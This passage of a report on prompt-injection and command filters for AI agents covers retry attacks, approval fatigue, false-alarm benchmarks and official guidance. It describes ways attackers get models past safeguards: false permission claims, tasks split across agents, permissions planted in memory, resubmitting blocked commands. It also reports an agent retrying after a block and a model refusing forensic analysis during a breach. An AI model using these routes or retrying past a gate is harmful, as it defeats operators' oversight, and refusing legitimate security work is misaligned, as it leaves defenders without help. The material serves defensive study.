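Attempts are often not independent, and whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk depends on why the filter misses attacks. A word counter gives identical text the same result every time, so resubmitting it 20 times leaves the attacker's chance of success at 5%. Suppose instead that the filter misses half the attacks of one type and catches all others. If that type makes up a tenth of all attacks, the average miss rate is still 5%. An attacker limited to one randomly chosen type has about a 10% chance of success after 20 attempts, but an attacker who can choose the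 weak type has a 50% chance on the first.

Repeating a blocked command may get it past a neural gate as inconsistent as Claude Code's checker. This can happen without an attacker if an agent keeps trying to finish its task after a block.

Failed attempts leave evidence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack. If a screen misses each attempt independently 5% of the time, an attacker fails 19 times on average before succeeding, which gives an alert operator plenty of warning. With a recall of 0.26, the average drops to about 0.35 failures, and most attackers get through on the first attempt.

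### Approval fatigue and misplaced trust

Human approval is a common backup for a weak filter, but people tire of it. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that many developers let coding agents run with automatic acceptance on. Arcjet's *AI agent security* describes a reviewer who sees twenty routine lookups and one request to change code, and clicks through them all. Arcjet sells security software and argues this point without measuring it, so the decline Anthropic measured over its testers' sessions is better evidence.

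*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, is harder to quantify here. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes a risk in which attackers exploit people's excessive trust in an agent to get unsafe actions approved. That risk concerns trust in what the agent tells the user, not in a filter's verdict. Neither the guide nor Anthropic's experiment shows how far h′ falls when a reviewer knows that a filter has already passed a command. An operator could measure this by showing reviewers harmless and harmful test commands, with only some of each labeled "passed".

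### False alarms and the temptation to loosen a filter

False alarms give operators a reason to weaken a filter or turn it off. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure false alarms caused by harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. They picked out words that ranked much higher by frequency in collections of attacks than in collections of harmless prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise narrowed down the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third with one of these words, a third with two and a third with three. In a typical prompt, a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning.

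All the filters in the table are neural models from 2024 or earlier, and they screened prompts and documents, not outgoing commands. The data in the last two columns come from other collections.

| Filter | NotInject prompts wrongly flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99% | 73% | 97% |
| Deepset's classifier | 95% | 66% | 92% |
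| Fmops' classifier | 94% | 65% | 94% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43% | 14% | 49% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| InjecGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |

Trigger words had the clearest effect on Protect AI v2, whose false-positive rate tripled on NotInject. The first three filters also flagged about two-thirds or more of the other harmless texts, so trigger words explain only part of their errors. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one NotInject prompt, but it missed most of the attacks.

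To reduce false alarms in their classifier, InjecGuard, Li and Liu fed it every word fragment in its vocabulary separately. Any fragment it classified as an attack revealed a bias, because a single fragment contains no instruction. They then generated 1,000 harmless prompts containing the misclassified fragments and retrained the classifier from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76% to 77%, so retraining can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. However, they produced the new training prompts in much the same way as the test prompts, so the improvement would probably be smaller on other prompts.

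More recent results look much better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard flagged no NotInject prompts, and IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. But Llama Guard 3 flagged just one prompt, as it had in 2024, so the improvement may partly reflect a different choice of guards. Many of the guards in the newer test look for harmful content in general, while most of the earlier ones specialised in injections. Good results on prompts also don't guarantee good results on commands. Granite Guardian wrongly blocked almost half of the harmless shell commands in the CARE test, although that test may have used a different version.

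A filter that only counts words should be especially prone to such errors, because NotInject was built using differences in word frequency, the same kind of evidence the filter relies on. Loosening such a filter to reduce false alarms can make it miss many more attacks. Akinrele and Gowda's word counter, tested on their chat prompts with lookalikes, caught 75% of attacks when it could flag 10% of harmless prompts, but 23% when it could flag only 1%. In a set of 10,000 prompts with 10 attacks, the stricter limit would reduce false alarms from about 1,000 to 100 but increase the expected number of missed attacks from 2.5 to 7.7. Users would immediately notice the drop in false alarms but might never notice the additional missed attacks. An operator who kept quoting the 75% detection rate would then be giving false assurance.

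Over-blocking can also harm security directly. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that, during a July 2026 breach, the main cloud model at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the company's response. The refusal came from the model's built-in safeguards, not a separate filter, but a security team that has lost time this way has a strong reason to want weaker checks before the next emergency.

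### How real attackers phrase their requests

In August 2026, Cisco's security group, Talos, examined prompt logs that attackers' AI tools had left behind. Its report, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, reports no sophisticated encoding. Most attackers claimed to have permission, for instance by saying they owned the target or were competing in a security contest, and the models usually complied. Others split a task across sessions, stored blanket permissions in the model's memory or described the work in neutral terms.

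This supports the defenders' point that many attackers make little effort, so a filter can be useful even if cryptography or an automated search would defeat it.

But these prompts contained very little that a surface filter could detect. A plain claim of permission has ordinary punctuation and capitals, and may contain no suspicious words. The operators of one attack toolkit, Hephaestus, favoured neutral verbs and divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, so that no single agent's task looked like a complete attack. Such instructions would be as hard to catch by counting keywords as "please clear out every backup".

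A filter that flagged claims of permission would also stop honest people. Cisco Talos found what appeared to be a legitimate researcher whose files listed the systems a company had authorised for testing. A criminal can write an identical list, so somebody has to check with the company to find out whether the permission is real.

The logs are limited evidence because they come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, and the researchers don't give the share who used each approach. Attackers also didn't need elaborate disguises while simple claims worked. If a filter started blocking those claims, some would switch methods. After a model refused one attacker, the attacker moved to an uncensored model, which completed the work.

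The logs also show attackers directing their own agents and testing whether the models would help, whereas most operators mainly need to stop injections and accidents in agents that work for them. Some of the outgoing commands were easier to recognise than the prompts because they ran well-known scanning tools. But a gate on an attacker's own computer offers little protection when the attacker can switch it off. One attacker's settings approved 121 command patterns in advance.

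### What official bodies advise

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He argues that no product can completely remove the risk of injection, because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He advises developers to concentrate on fixed limits, set outside the model, on what a system can do. For example, a model processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

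Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the NCSC, later gave broader advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend injection filters, but describe input controls as a partial remedy and warn against relying on any single mechanism. They also recommend lists of forbidden actions. This is compatible with David C's warning, which is about lists of forbidden phrases in incoming content.

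The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Their examples include network transfers and deleting critical records. They also acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Approval is therefore practical only for a small number of high-impact actions. For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

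OWASP's advice is similar. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) named hijacked behaviour, misused tools and abused privileges among the main threats to agents. Its guide to agent security, reproduced in Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, lists filtering for known injection patterns alongside treating all outside data as untrusted and separating instructions from data. Sample code in the guide holds any call to a sensitive tool until the user confirms it.

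NIST is still working on its guidance for agents. It asked for comments on whether its existing frameworks need additions for them, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that most respondents wanted NIST to extend those frameworks instead of creating a new one. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes plans to adapt NIST's general security controls to single agents and groups of agents, but the project page listed no draft for either on 20 October 2026.

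Neither the NCSC post nor the six agencies' guidance specifies an acceptable miss rate. An operator can add a filter as advised without knowing how much protection it provides.

### Using a surface filter honestly

Logging is the safest use for a surface filter because a log entry doesn't authorise anything. It also lets an operator measure the filter before relying on it. Searching the passed commands for misses would take too long, since only about one in 1,300 is harmful in the example. Testing the filter on known harmful commands, which the software never executes, is more practical. If the filter catches 26 out of 100, its true recall on commands of that kind is probably between 18% and 35%.

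A weak filter can also help with triage, or deciding what a person should look at first. In the example, about 1 flagged command in 78 is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall, so a reviewer who starts with the flagged commands finds harmful ones about 13 times as fast as one who picks at random. The unflagged commands must still get every check they would have had without the filter. Surface features can also sort text by subject. Zhang and colleagues used features of sentence structure to assign prompts to five fields, such as medicine and coding, and reached an average F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.20 by chance and 0.74 for a neural representation. A system could use the predicted field to choose a specialised check without treating any text as safe.

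Anyone who sees the verdict should also see the filter's miss rate, the types of text and attack used in the test, and the test date. "Not flagged; this filter missed 74% of attacks from unfamiliar chat collections" is much harder to misread than "passed". The operator should repeat the test, including reworded attacks, after changing a threshold, the agent's tools or the model.

Finally, the operator should keep permission limits, backups and human approval for high-stakes actions even after adding the filter. Before deployment, the operator can ask what would happen if the filter passed every command. If the agent could destroy the only copy of a database, the operator needs to restrict the agent or protect the database first.
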